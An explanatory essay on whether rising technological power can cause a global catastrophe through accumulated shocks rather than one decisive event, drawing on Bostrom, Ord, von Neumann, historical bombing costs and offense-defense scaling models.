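# Can growing technological power bring about a global catastrophe without a single decisive event?

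## What it means to cross a catastrophe threshold without a decisive event

Discussions of global catastrophe from technology usually centre on one event, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Other arguments concern the growth of technological power as a whole. As people become able to do more, they also become able to do more harm, deliberately or by accident. On this view, if their ability to contain harm does not keep pace, a catastrophe becomes likely, even if no single invention, war or decision is enough to cause it.

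Suppose that over three decades a virus escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic, a war closes the main shipping routes, and cyberattacks leave the power grids unreliable. The world survives each of these and repairs some of the damage. Then two poor harvests come in a row. The world has survived worse harvests before, but this time the grain stores are low, few ships sail, the fertiliser plants lack power, and more than a billion people starve. It would be odd to blame the weather alone, or to single out the war or the pandemic, since the world got through both.

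### How much harm counts

A global catastrophe is very severe harm on a planetary scale, from which people may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as recoverable. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) counts extinction, an irreversible worldwide collapse, and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes.

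The catastrophe threshold is the level of harm beyond which an outcome counts as a global catastrophe. An argument that catastrophe is "likely" is hard to check until someone specifies that level. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defines "civilisational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for more than a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion deaths. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the people then living, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most, with most of the recovery coming within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know how much harm would justify drastic remedies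 such as mass surveillance or a world government, and he thought people would accept a good deal to avoid a nuclear holocaust even if humanity would survive it.

This definition fits sudden harm better than slow harm because it sets a period for the economic loss but not for the deaths. If 15 per cent of humanity died in one winter, that would clearly be a catastrophe, but the same number of early deaths spread across a century might never show up as a break in the population figures. Anyone who argues that a catastrophe can be slow therefore has to say over what period the harm counts.

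Bostrom's definition also uses the word "event", but it cannot depend much on that word, because one of the dangers in the same paper is a much worse version of global warming, in which a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Ord, however, takes catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" in a 2020 essay for the United Nations Development Programme, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On that usage, no catastrophe can come about without a decisive event, and what happened to the starving world described above was not a catastrophe. This seems a poor way to settle a question about what can happen. It is better to define "catastrophe" by the amount of harm and leave open how the harm came about.

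### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that growing technological power leads towards catastrophe may mean any of the following:

- (a) Rising hazard: the yearly chance of catastrophe climbs until catastrophe is likely, though it still arrives as an event.
- (b) Accumulated damage: harm builds up until an ordinary shock is enough.
- (c) Default devastation: capability, meaning what people can bring about with the technology available, reaches a level at which devastation is what happens unless something unusual prevents it.

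The hazard rate is the probability that a civilisation suffers a catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. A rising hazard rate is like a game of Russian roulette in which the player spins the cylinder before each pull and someone adds a bullet every few rounds. The earlier pulls do the player no harm, so he is as healthy before the round that kills him as he was before the first.

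Ord uses the same image and guesses that the risk of existential catastrophe was one in a hundred over the twentieth century and is one in six over the present one. Ord expects it to rise in each later century if humanity's power keeps outgrowing its wisdom. These are one philosopher's judgements, and there is no record of past frequencies to check them against. Ord also denies that extinction is inevitable or even the most likely outcome. The new dangers that worry Ord most, from biotechnology and AI, are expected to be sudden and caused by a few people. On this view a decisive event does occur, but it didn't have to be any particular one, because a world that avoids nuclear war still has to avoid an engineered pandemic.

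Accumulated damage to a civilisation works like metal fatigue in a bridge. Each lorry puts far too little strain on the steel to break it, but the repeated strain opens tiny cracks that lengthen over time. Eventually the weakened bridge collapses under a lorry no heavier than the thousands before it. The bridge's strength corresponds to a civilisation's resilience, which is the size of shock it can absorb and still recover from.

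Kasirzadeh states this claim most explicitly, arguing that in the case of AI, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total, and to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons. The second comparison seems wrong. A new warhead raises the chance of a catastrophe, but it doesn't weaken power grids, harvests or governments. The build-up is therefore a case of rising hazard rather than gradual weakening, and the comparison shows how easily the two are confused.

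*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) describes a related mechanism for technology in general. It argues that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each technology arrives as a shock, which laws, customs and treaties then absorb. It also argues that in recent decades the shocks have come faster, while the institutions that absorb them have weakened and grown rigid. One of its examples is a success, as nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the case that these institutions are declining has to rest on newer problems. The first ones it names, social media and industrial junk food, are far below any catastrophe threshold, but they do illustrate how a society might fall behind in absorbing such shocks.

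Bostrom illustrates default devastation with a tool that anyone can misuse. He asks what would have followed if making a nuclear bomb had required only some glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would want to use it, out of hatred or delusion or for ransom, and a few in every hundred million would be enough. Hundreds of people, with no common plan, would each destroy a city. No single explosion would kill anywhere near 15 per cent of the world's population, but together they would devastate civilisation.

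"By default" makes this a conditional claim, which holds unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom treats it as an open question whether any technology that dangerous lies ahead. The claim also doesn't settle whether a decisive event takes place. If five moderately skilled people could spend a year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, devastation would again be the default, but a single act would cause it. In the story of the easy bomb, no explosion is decisive, but one discovery is, since everything follows from it. For no single invention to be decisive, the dangerous level of technology has to come from many advances together. Bostrom's formal wording allows for that, since it includes the phrase "a set of capabilities".

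All three claims could be true of the same world. Cheap weapons, for example, would raise the hazard rate, and each attack would leave the world less resilient to the next. But evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. A near miss such as the Cuban missile crisis is evidence about the hazard rate, but it provides little evidence about whether damage accumulates. The hazard could rise even if the world recovered fully after every shock, and damage could accumulate even while large wars and pandemics became rarer.

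### Decisive events and triggers

A decisive event is large enough to cause the catastrophe whatever condition the civilisation was in beforehand. A trigger is the last event before a collapse, and the civilisation would have survived it without the earlier damage. The test for telling them apart is whether the event would still have led to the catastrophe if that earlier damage had not occurred.

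An asteroid ten kilometres across easily passes the test for a decisive event, because its impact would end even a world with a century of peace, full granaries and excellent governments behind it. (If the world could deflect the asteroid, there would be no impact to test.) Bostrom names a species-destroying impact as probably the only significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. A much smaller asteroid that dimmed the sun enough to spoil two harvests would be a trigger in the depleted world imagined at the start, which would not survive it, although a well-stocked world would.

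The test needs a restriction when people cause the disaster. If we remove everything that came before, almost nothing people do is decisive, because there is no nuclear war without decades of weapons-building. We therefore remove only the earlier events that weakened civilisation, and keep those that gave it the means to cause the disaster. An all-out nuclear war then counts as a decisive event, at least if the smoke from burning cities would darken the sky for years and starve billions, as Ord describes, because this could happen to a world that was in perfect health the day before.

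Where the event begins and ends also matters. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on board, refused his consent. The torpedo alone would have sunk some American ships. Only the war that might have followed could have crossed a catastrophe threshold, and Ord puts the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent. A small act that can set off a decisive event by escalation is quite different from one that brings down an already weakened society.

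*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word "decisive" differently, calling a failure decisive if a clear incident sets it off, even if the vulnerability built up beforehand. Its small-scale example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of market value vanished in minutes before people stepped in. Under the counterfactual test, an incident that does its harm only because vulnerability had already built up is a trigger rather than a decisive event.

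Kasirzadeh's own scenario does not fit the theory well. It is set in 2040, after years of disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment, and the final shock is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents that leaves billions of people without electricity. The theory calls for a modest disturbance at this point, but blackouts on that scale are so severe that a healthy civilisation might also suffer terribly. A smaller attack would illustrate the theory better.

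Some routes to catastrophe have no trigger. Bostrom's list of ways humanity's future could fail includes "whimpers", in which a technologically advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until almost everything of value has gone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence step by step, lists this idea and Kasirzadeh's as earlier work on the same theme. Kasirzadeh's story ends with a collapse on a particular date, whereas no single event carries a whimper across the threshold.

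The outbreak of war in 1914 shows how hard the test can be to apply. The First World War fell well short of Bostrom's threshold, so it is only an analogy for a global catastrophe, but it has the right structure. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and less than six weeks later most of Europe's great powers were fighting. The shooting was surely not decisive, since assassins had killed an Austrian empress in 1898 and the kings of Italy, Portugal and Greece between 1900 and 1913 without starting a general war.

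Whether the shooting of Franz Ferdinand was a trigger depends on how the previous decade had affected Europe, and the same facts support opposite readings. Between 1905 and 1913 the powers went through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a general war. Perhaps each crisis left governments less willing to give way as Russia had over Bosnia in 1909, and the damage accumulated as it does in metal fatigue. Or perhaps the European system absorbed these shocks quite well, and failed because of what a few men chose to do in July 1914.

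The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that leaders in Berlin had been willing to bring on a great war to achieve their aims. If he was right, the event to test is their decision, and a great power's decision to fight might have brought war to Europe even if the preceding decade had been calm. Ord, in a passing remark, takes the more forgiving view that the war began without any side wanting it. Physicists can calculate what an asteroid impact of a given size would do to any inhabited planet. Nobody has a comparable model of European diplomacy, and nobody can rerun July 1914 without the earlier Bosnian crisis to see whether war would still have broken out.

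## The pendulum and grandfather-clock arguments

Without a model to calculate with, people often reason by analogy, and they usually compare a society's ups and downs to a pendulum. Most people who use this analogy mean to reassure. *Swinging back and forth* (2019), a newspaper column about technology in the Inquirer, argues that each new discovery sends out a wave of change that eventually wanes, because a pendulum that has gone far enough in one direction has to swing back.

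In the pendulum argument, societies alternate between better and worse periods, such as peace and war, or plenty and famine. As capability grows, people can do more in both, so the good periods get better and the bad ones get worse. Each bad period still ends, but that is no longer reassuring, because the harm done before it ends keeps growing.

The grandfather-clock argument puts this pendulum inside a wooden case. A pendulum that swings a few degrees to each side never touches the wood. If the swing keeps widening and the case stays the same width, the pendulum must eventually strike it, even though nobody has knocked the clock over and no swing was much wider than the one before. The case corresponds to the catastrophe threshold. (A real case has two sides, but an unusually good decade does a civilisation no harm, so only one of them matters here.)

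Neither image has a recognised author or a standard wording, so any version of them is a reconstruction. The clock's case matters more than the pendulum, because a pendulum in the open can swing ever wider without hitting anything. Likewise, growing ups and downs are not enough on their own to predict a catastrophe.

### The premises

Without the clockwork, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability keeps growing.
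2. The harm that people can do grows with it.
3. The catastrophe threshold stays where it is, or rises more slowly than the possible harm.
4. Shocks keep coming.
5. Damping, meaning anything that makes shocks smaller or shorter, does not keep pace.

If all of this goes on for long enough, some shock or other will carry the civilisation past the threshold.

The premise about growth concerns technology as a whole, since single technologies often stop improving. Gabe and Shimi find two patterns in measures such as the time it takes to travel round the world or to send a book's worth of text from Paris to Shanghai. Each measure hardly changes for most of history and then improves sharply after about 1850. Some then level off at a physical limit, as the speed of messages has, while others are still improving. Erasmatazz's *Why all advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves* (2025) adds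 that demand can also set a limit, since hardly anyone would buy more paper clips if they became ten times cheaper. But new kinds of product keep appearing because old technologies combine. Farming, irrigation and the wheel together made the watermill possible, and the more technologies a civilisation has, the more combinations it can try.

Erasmatazz describes an imaginary planet called Ludd, where the law requires years of research into every new technology and forbids its use until protective measures are in place. Such a civilisation would be safe from overly rapid progress if it had no rivals. But technology gives military and economic power to those who use it, so a society that waits risks losing out to one that doesn't. This argument depends on competition, so it would be much weaker in a world with a single government.

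The premises about the threshold and about damping are easy to confuse. A civilisation can keep the pendulum from hitting the case by widening the case, which raises the threshold, or by shortening the swing, which is damping. Full granaries widen the case, because it then takes a worse harvest to starve people. A treaty that stops a war in its first week shortens the swing. The argument requires harm to grow faster than both kinds of protection, and whether it does is an empirical question that neither image can settle.

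The premises support claim (a), a rising hazard rate. They don't support claim (b), accumulated damage, because a pendulum that narrowly misses the case doesn't damage it. To support (b), we would have to add that near misses crack the case, or that recovery from one shock is so slow that the next arrives before it is complete. If the hazard rate rises far enough, the result is claim (c), default devastation, because once an ordinary swing is as wide as the case, only something unusual can prevent a collision.

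In the simplest version of the argument, the catastrophe still has a decisive event, because the shock that crosses the threshold is large enough to count as one. As with the risks that worry Ord, though, that shock didn't have to be any particular event.

### What happens when the spread widens

Suppose that a civilisation suffers one shock a year and that the sizes of the shocks follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The centre of the curve is an average year. The standard deviation measures how widely the years spread around it, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the centre. Now put the catastrophe threshold five standard deviations out on the bad side. The chance of crossing it in a given year is

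p = 1 − Φ(T/σ)

where T is the distance from the centre to the threshold, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With T/σ equal to 5, p is about 1 in 3.5 million. The table shows what happens as the spread and the threshold change.

| Spread (σ) | Threshold (T) | T/σ | Yearly chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
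| 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 6 |

Widening the spread by a quarter makes catastrophe about a hundred times more likely, and doubling it makes catastrophe more than 20,000 times more likely. But if the threshold, the size of shock needed to cause a catastrophe, grows by the same factor, the risk doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the two. The argument that growing capability raises the risk therefore holds only if the spread grows by a larger factor than the threshold.

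The risk rises when the threshold grows proportionally less than the spread, even if both grow by the same amount. If the spread goes from 1 to 2 and the threshold from 5 to 6, the gap between them stays the same, but the yearly risk becomes nearly 5,000 times higher.

This weakens part of the argument in Erasmatazz, which offers two pictures of a society falling behind its technology. In one, people spend the first half of their lives learning how the world works and gain the power to change it only in the second half, so a society always fits the technology of about forty years ago. If technology grows geometrically, meaning by the same percentage every year, the gap widens, and the essay concludes that collapse is inevitable. But the share of its technology that the society can cope with stays the same. If technology doubles every forty years, a society with a forty-year lag can always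 cope with half of what it has, so its risk, on the reckoning above, would be steady. The essay's conclusion requires the growth itself to speed up. If the doubling time falls to twenty years, the same society can cope with only a quarter of what it has.

The essay's other picture has society adapting at a fixed rate while technology grows at an accelerating one. In this case the ratio of adaptation to technology does fall towards zero, so the argument is much stronger. But the evidence for a fixed rate is thin. Much of it is the writer's own experience of televisions and telephones with too many features to learn. A society can adapt without each of its members adapting. For example, most people are fairly safe from electric shocks at home without knowing anything about wiring regulations.

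The jump from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 160 is so large in good part because the bell curve makes extreme events very rare to begin with. Wars and epidemics have much heavier tails, and a few of the largest account for a large share of all the deaths. If the chance of exceeding a given size fell with the square of that size, doubling the spread would multiply the risk by four instead of 20,000. The risk would also start far higher, so the civilisation would have been in some danger all along.

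The example also assumes that the whole curve widens, so ordinary bad years get worse along with the very worst. Some technologies have a different effect. Nuclear weapons, for instance, have made the worst possible year far worse since 1945 while adding very little to the deaths in a typical one. This difference affects how much warning people get. In the world where the spread has doubled, for every shock that crosses the threshold there should be two or three others that get at least four-fifths of the way there. In a world with a terrible new weapon but otherwise calm years, death tolls might look normal until someone used the weapon.

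### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that science outruns institutions is at least a century old. In *Manhood of Humanity*, Alfred Korzybski (1921) proposed a science of "human engineering" to protect society from "periodical collapses". He thought these collapses happen because natural science advances geometrically, while law and other social institutions advance arithmetically. If both start at 1, and science doubles each generation while institutions gain 1, then after five generations science is at 32 and institutions are at 6. In Korzybski's account, the strain between them grows until the social balance breaks, and people then make the adjustment by force.

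This argument has the right mathematical form, because the ratio gets worse as well as the gap, but it lacks support for its numbers. Xenodochy, a website that goes through the book's mathematics, points out that Korzybski asserts without argument that each generation multiplies what it inherits instead of adding to it. The claim that institutions grow slowly and arithmetically needs an argument just as much. The mechanism is also closer to an earthquake fault than to a pendulum, since strain builds up until the fault slips and relieves it. If a war or revolution brings institutions up to date, it also makes the next few decades safer. The argument therefore leads to catastrophe only if each correction closes a bigger gap than the last, with more powerful weapons available.

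Between the wars, many people came to fear that each new war would bring more destructive weapons and that this would eventually destroy civilisation, as Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts. The idea appeared even in books on other subjects. T. A. Rickard's *Man and Metals* (1932) warned that misuse of the products that had brought humanity out of savagery now threatened civilisation. The next war did bring more destructive weapons, ending with two atomic bombs, but civilisation survived, so the rest of the prediction was wrong or at least premature.

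The closest parallel to the clock's fixed case is the Earth's fixed size in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay by John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb. He argued that the industrial revolution had depended on a "safety factor", which was that there was always more room. Human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities, so people usually used faster machines to do bigger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time. Each operation therefore affected a larger area. For a century and a half, new territories and larger political units absorbed the effects, but the size of the Earth limits how long this can continue.

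Von Neumann wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was big enough. After 1945, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He predicted that every nation would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

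Von Neumann concluded that the danger lay in technological power as such, with the bomb only the extreme case, and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilise the world. He suggested, for example, that people could melt ice fields by scattering a thin layer of coloured dust on them, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways, and that measures in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries. The knowledge needed to do this for good purposes would also make climatic warfare possible. He therefore considered banning the worst inventions a "pseudosolution". The sciences are too closely interwoven for a partial ban to last, and any authority strong enough to enforce one worldwide would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems.

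An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Can We Survive Technology by John von Neumann*, recommends the essay but disagrees with this last step, its apparent verdict on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If people can choose the order in which technologies arrive, they may be able to put protections in place before they are needed, which in the clock analogy means widening the case before the pendulum's swing reaches it.

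Von Neumann's finite Earth is a good reason to think that harm can no longer stay local, but a weaker reason to think that the threshold for catastrophe is fixed. Fewer than three billion people were alive in 1955, so Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population would have meant some 400 million deaths, about a third of what it would mean today on a planet of the same size. What the world can withstand depends on its food stores, its medicine and how quickly it can rebuild, and von Neumann was struck by how well industrial life had recovered from the recent wars, especially in the worst-hit areas. A finite Earth also limits the pendulum's swing, because extra range adds nothing once a missile can reach every point on the globe.

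In the essay, von Neumann expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, but he declined to say whether there would be a war. Arsenals grew enormously, and the superpowers did not fight each other. It is hard to say what would have led him to admit a mistake.

Gabriel Alfour, the Gabe of Gabe and Shimi, presents much the same idea as a graph in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). The graph plots over time the blast radius of the biggest bomb that people can build, or can build for under a million dollars. At some point the radius covers the whole Earth, and it isn't clear that our institutions could stop anyone from setting the bomb off. Alfour calls this a metaphor that could equally stand for biological weapons.

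Taken literally, the graph of the biggest bomb has been flat since 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons. It was over 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but its blast reached only about fifteen times as far, because blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. Nobody has tested a bigger one, partly because several smaller warheads do more damage for the same weight. A graph of the destructive power a million dollars will buy could keep rising, but it would show how many people can do great harm rather than how much harm is possible.

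Alfour's other, more revealing thought experiment resembles Bostrom's easy bomb. It supposes that nuclear weapons cost less than a thousand dollars to build and compares how people in two worlds would react. People in a world with good enough institutions would be delighted and start planning feats of geoengineering, whereas people in ours would be terrified. The two worlds have the same capability and differ only in damping. To show how far institutions lag, Alfour mentions constitutions that are some 250 years old and assume people travel by horse. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, replies that the United States would do better to follow its constitution more carefully, and doubts that people today could write a much better one. Greenberg seems right that a constitution's age is weak evidence that it is inadequate. The institutions that deal most directly with nuclear weapons,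 such as the international inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are in any case younger than the weapons.

### What a real pendulum does

The argument requires a pendulum's swings to widen, but a pendulum left to itself loses energy to air resistance and friction at the pivot, so its swings narrow until it stops. A grandfather clock keeps going because a slowly falling weight gives the pendulum a small push on each swing. Each push adds about the same energy, but friction removes more energy from a wide swing than from a narrow one. The swing therefore widens only until friction removes as much energy as the push adds, and then it stays at that width.

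For small swings the energy of a pendulum is ½mgLθ², where m is the mass of the bob, g is the strength of gravity, L is the length of the pendulum and θ is the widest angle it reaches. If friction removes a fraction f of this energy on each swing and the push adds an amount e, the two balance when

θ = √(2e / fmgL)

Doubling the width of the swing would require a push four times as energetic or a quarter of the friction.

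The swing keeps widening only if the drive keeps growing faster than the damping, or if the damping keeps weakening. If capability levelled off at a high level and the damping stayed the same, the swing would be wide but steady. The argument therefore needs the fifth premise as well as the claim that technology keeps getting stronger.

Friction also protects the clock, because a wider swing meets more of it. Something similar happens in politics. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But friction acts on every swing automatically, whereas governments have to negotiate treaties and can leave them, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

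### Whether societies swing at all

Some critics think the pendulum is a bad analogy. One objection, published on the economics website Econlib, is that social change has no clear period, the time a pendulum takes to come back. Most short-run changes in society are irregular, because people would anticipate regular ones and flatten them out. If everyone expects a share price to rise tomorrow, for example, they buy today. Long cycles are no easier to find. World income per person shows none, and tyranny and liberty have hardly taken turns, since tyranny has been nearly universal and liberty rare and recent. Some economists have believed in waves of fifty or sixty years, named after Nikolai Kondratieff, but in Econlib's view these lack both a sound theory and good evidence.

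A pendulum also needs a restoring force. Gravity pulls the bob back towards the middle, and pulls harder the further out it goes, but nothing so dependable pulls a country back from war or dictatorship. The country may not even have a fixed middle to return to. Von Neumann observed that fairly small technological changes profoundly transform political and social relationships, so a society may come out of a bad period with a quite different idea of what is normal.

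G. K. Chesterton disliked the image for another reason. In a 1910 essay quoted in Monday Morning Memo (2014), he called it shameful to think that Man must go from one extreme to the other, and added, "It is only when he is dead that he swings." The joke is about hanging, but it reflects a serious difference, which is that people, unlike pendulums, can sometimes see the case they are swinging in.

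The worked example needs shocks of varying size, a spread that widens and a threshold that lags, but it doesn't need a pendulum, so the shocks can come at irregular intervals. Econlib's criticism weakens the pendulum's use as reassurance more than it weakens this argument, because without a regular swing nothing guarantees that a bad period will end. The danger is greater still without a restoring force. If nothing undid the effects of each year's shock, they would add up, and with the numbers in the first row of the table the total after twenty-five years would typically be as large as the threshold. Chesterton's point does count against the argument, or at least against the claim that the collision is inevitable, because whether the threshold rises and whether damping keeps pace depend partly on what people choose to do once they see the danger.

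*The Buckling World Hypothesis*, a commentary on Bostrom's paper, uses a different mechanical analogy that avoids the problem with periods. It compares the world to a straight ruler with a force pressing on its ends. While the force is weak, the ruler springs back if nudged sideways. Beyond a certain force, the slightest nudge makes it bend and stay bent. The force stands for technology, and the straight ruler for today's world, in which states have only limited control over their citizens and no world government controls the states. The bent ruler stands for absolute tyranny or absolute anarchy, either of which would be hard to undo.

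The ruler fits a catastrophe without a decisive event better than the clock does. Shocks don't have to get bigger, because the growing force weakens the ruler's ability to recover from them, and once the force is strong enough, almost any nudge will make the ruler buckle. But tyranny and anarchy are political conditions, and someone would still have to show that they did enough harm to cross a catastrophe threshold. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* also concedes that it treats many kinds of vulnerability as a single breaking point. A ruler is about equally stiff along its whole length, whereas a country may cope well with epidemics and badly with coups.

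## Whether technology increases harm faster than protection

The grandfather-clock argument depends on technology increasing harm faster than protection. People usually expect this because destroying things is easier than building them. Gabe and Shimi argue that thermodynamics favours disorder over order, so breaking an egg, a glass or a building takes far less energy than making, maintaining or repairing one. For the same reason, they think it is easier to poison people than to cure them, and easier to wreck an environment than to manage it well.

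### From eggs to cities

Bricks can form a heap in vastly more ways than they can form a house, so a random shove is far more likely to ruin a house than to build one. This physical argument is sound, but it leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult. An attacker has to break a particular house while its owners try to prevent it, and the energy needed to break it is usually a small part of what an attack requires.

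The Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European theater of the Second World War. If they had all been TNT, they would have released about three terawatt-hours, roughly the electricity Germany now uses in two or three days. Getting the bombs to their targets was far harder than supplying that energy. Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys* puts Allied losses in the air war at 158,546 men and more than 40,000 aircraft.

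Thermodynamics also can't explain a trend, because its laws are the same now as they were in 1700. People have built much more than they have destroyed since then. If destruction has always been ten times easier than construction, the ratio of harm to protection hasn't changed, and neither has the risk. The argument needs evidence that destruction is becoming easier relative to protection.

Gabe and Shimi's main historical example is nuclear technology, which produced weapons about a decade before it produced civilian electricity. They attribute this order to there being many more ways to use a chain reaction for destruction than to generate power safely. But the war probably mattered at least as much, because the American government was paying for a bomb. With X-rays, the beneficial use came first. Doctors were using them to find broken bones within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen announcing their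 discovery at the end of 1895, and they have not become a significant weapon since.

### The price of a square mile

Some of the clearest figures on how technology changes the cost of destruction come from bombing. In March 1945 American bombers started a firestorm in Tokyo that burned 15.8 square miles, killed roughly 100,000 people and left a million homeless (Ralph, *Improvised Destruction*, 2023). In *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays on the atomic bomb, General H. H. Arnold, the wartime head of the US Army Air Forces, compared the cost of destroying a square mile of Tokyo with the cost of building it. Firebombing had been about 50 times cheaper than building, and the first atomic bombs raised the ratio to about 300.

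Arnold also thought that B-29s carrying atomic bombs could have done all their damage to Japan in one day. The bombs would have cost $200 million, according to *World War III Preview*, Time's review of the book. Arnold concluded that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy".

The ratios behind this sixfold rise within a few months omit the $2 billion cost of developing the bomb, which The Nation's *Atom Bomb* equated with the cost of nine days of war. If we charge all of it to a $200 million bombing campaign, the ratio falls from 300 to less than 30, which makes the atomic bomb worse value than fire. This applies only to the first campaign, because a country that has already paid for the factories can keep making bombs at the lower price.

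The ratios are also weak evidence about defence, since Japan had few means of stopping bombers by 1945. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought that, before the atomic bomb, air defence could have kept pace with attack and perhaps overtaken it. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he wrote that aircraft were flying faster and higher, but that radar and shells that exploded near their target more or less made up for this. Conventional bombing also took many raids to have a decisive effect, so defenders didn't have to stop every aircraft. If they shot down one bomber in ten on each raid, an attacker who couldn't replace the losses would have about a third of the force left after ten raids.

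Even a far better defence would fail against atomic bombs. The radar expert Louis Ridenour estimated in *One World or None* that active defences might stop at most nine in ten bombs. The attacker would then need ten bombs for every hit, and Arnold's ratio would drop to 30, still not far below what firebombing had achieved against a nearly defenceless Tokyo. A defence can win a conventional air war by stopping a tenth of the attackers, yet lose an atomic war even if it stops nine-tenths. For cities within reach of a nuclear power, harm therefore did outgrow protection, and it took only a few years.

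### What happens when both sides spend more

Whether other technologies follow the same pattern depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of doing harm compared with the cost of preventing or repairing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, leave out repair and compare what attackers and defenders spend. They note that an era has no single balance, because the balance depends on who is attacking and what they want to achieve. For example, a weapon that makes it easy to flatten a city may be of little use to an attacker who wants to occupy it.

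Scholars often express the balance between offense and defense as a fixed ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such assumptions often fail. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, the wall is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it. Twice the money would close the gap and make the wall far more than twice as effective. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had possessed twice the resources.

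They work out the effect in detail for software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D of them and fixes those. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so the attacker ends up with an average of

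A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws in the program, if each side finds two, each of the attacker's two has an eight in ten chance of still working, which gives an average of 1.6. The table shows what happens as both sides put in more effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number usable by the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
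| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later the defender has already found nearly all the flaws the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern, because large enough armies can defend the whole front and leave no weak point for a surprise attack.

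Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the attacker's success by the average. If a single flaw is enough to get in, the last column matters more, and its figures are much less encouraging. A defender who has fixed nine flaws out of ten still has a 90 per cent chance of being open to attack, so nearly all the benefit comes with the last repair. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows.

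The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. In practice, two sides using the same tool will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix them. But programmers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code, which helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated tools would decisively favour defence if they let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. Defenders would still have to install the repairs, and many organisations run old software for years after a fix is available. When the paper came out in 2019, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed. The tools have improved greatly since then, which moves both sides down the table, but it is hard to say which row they have reached.

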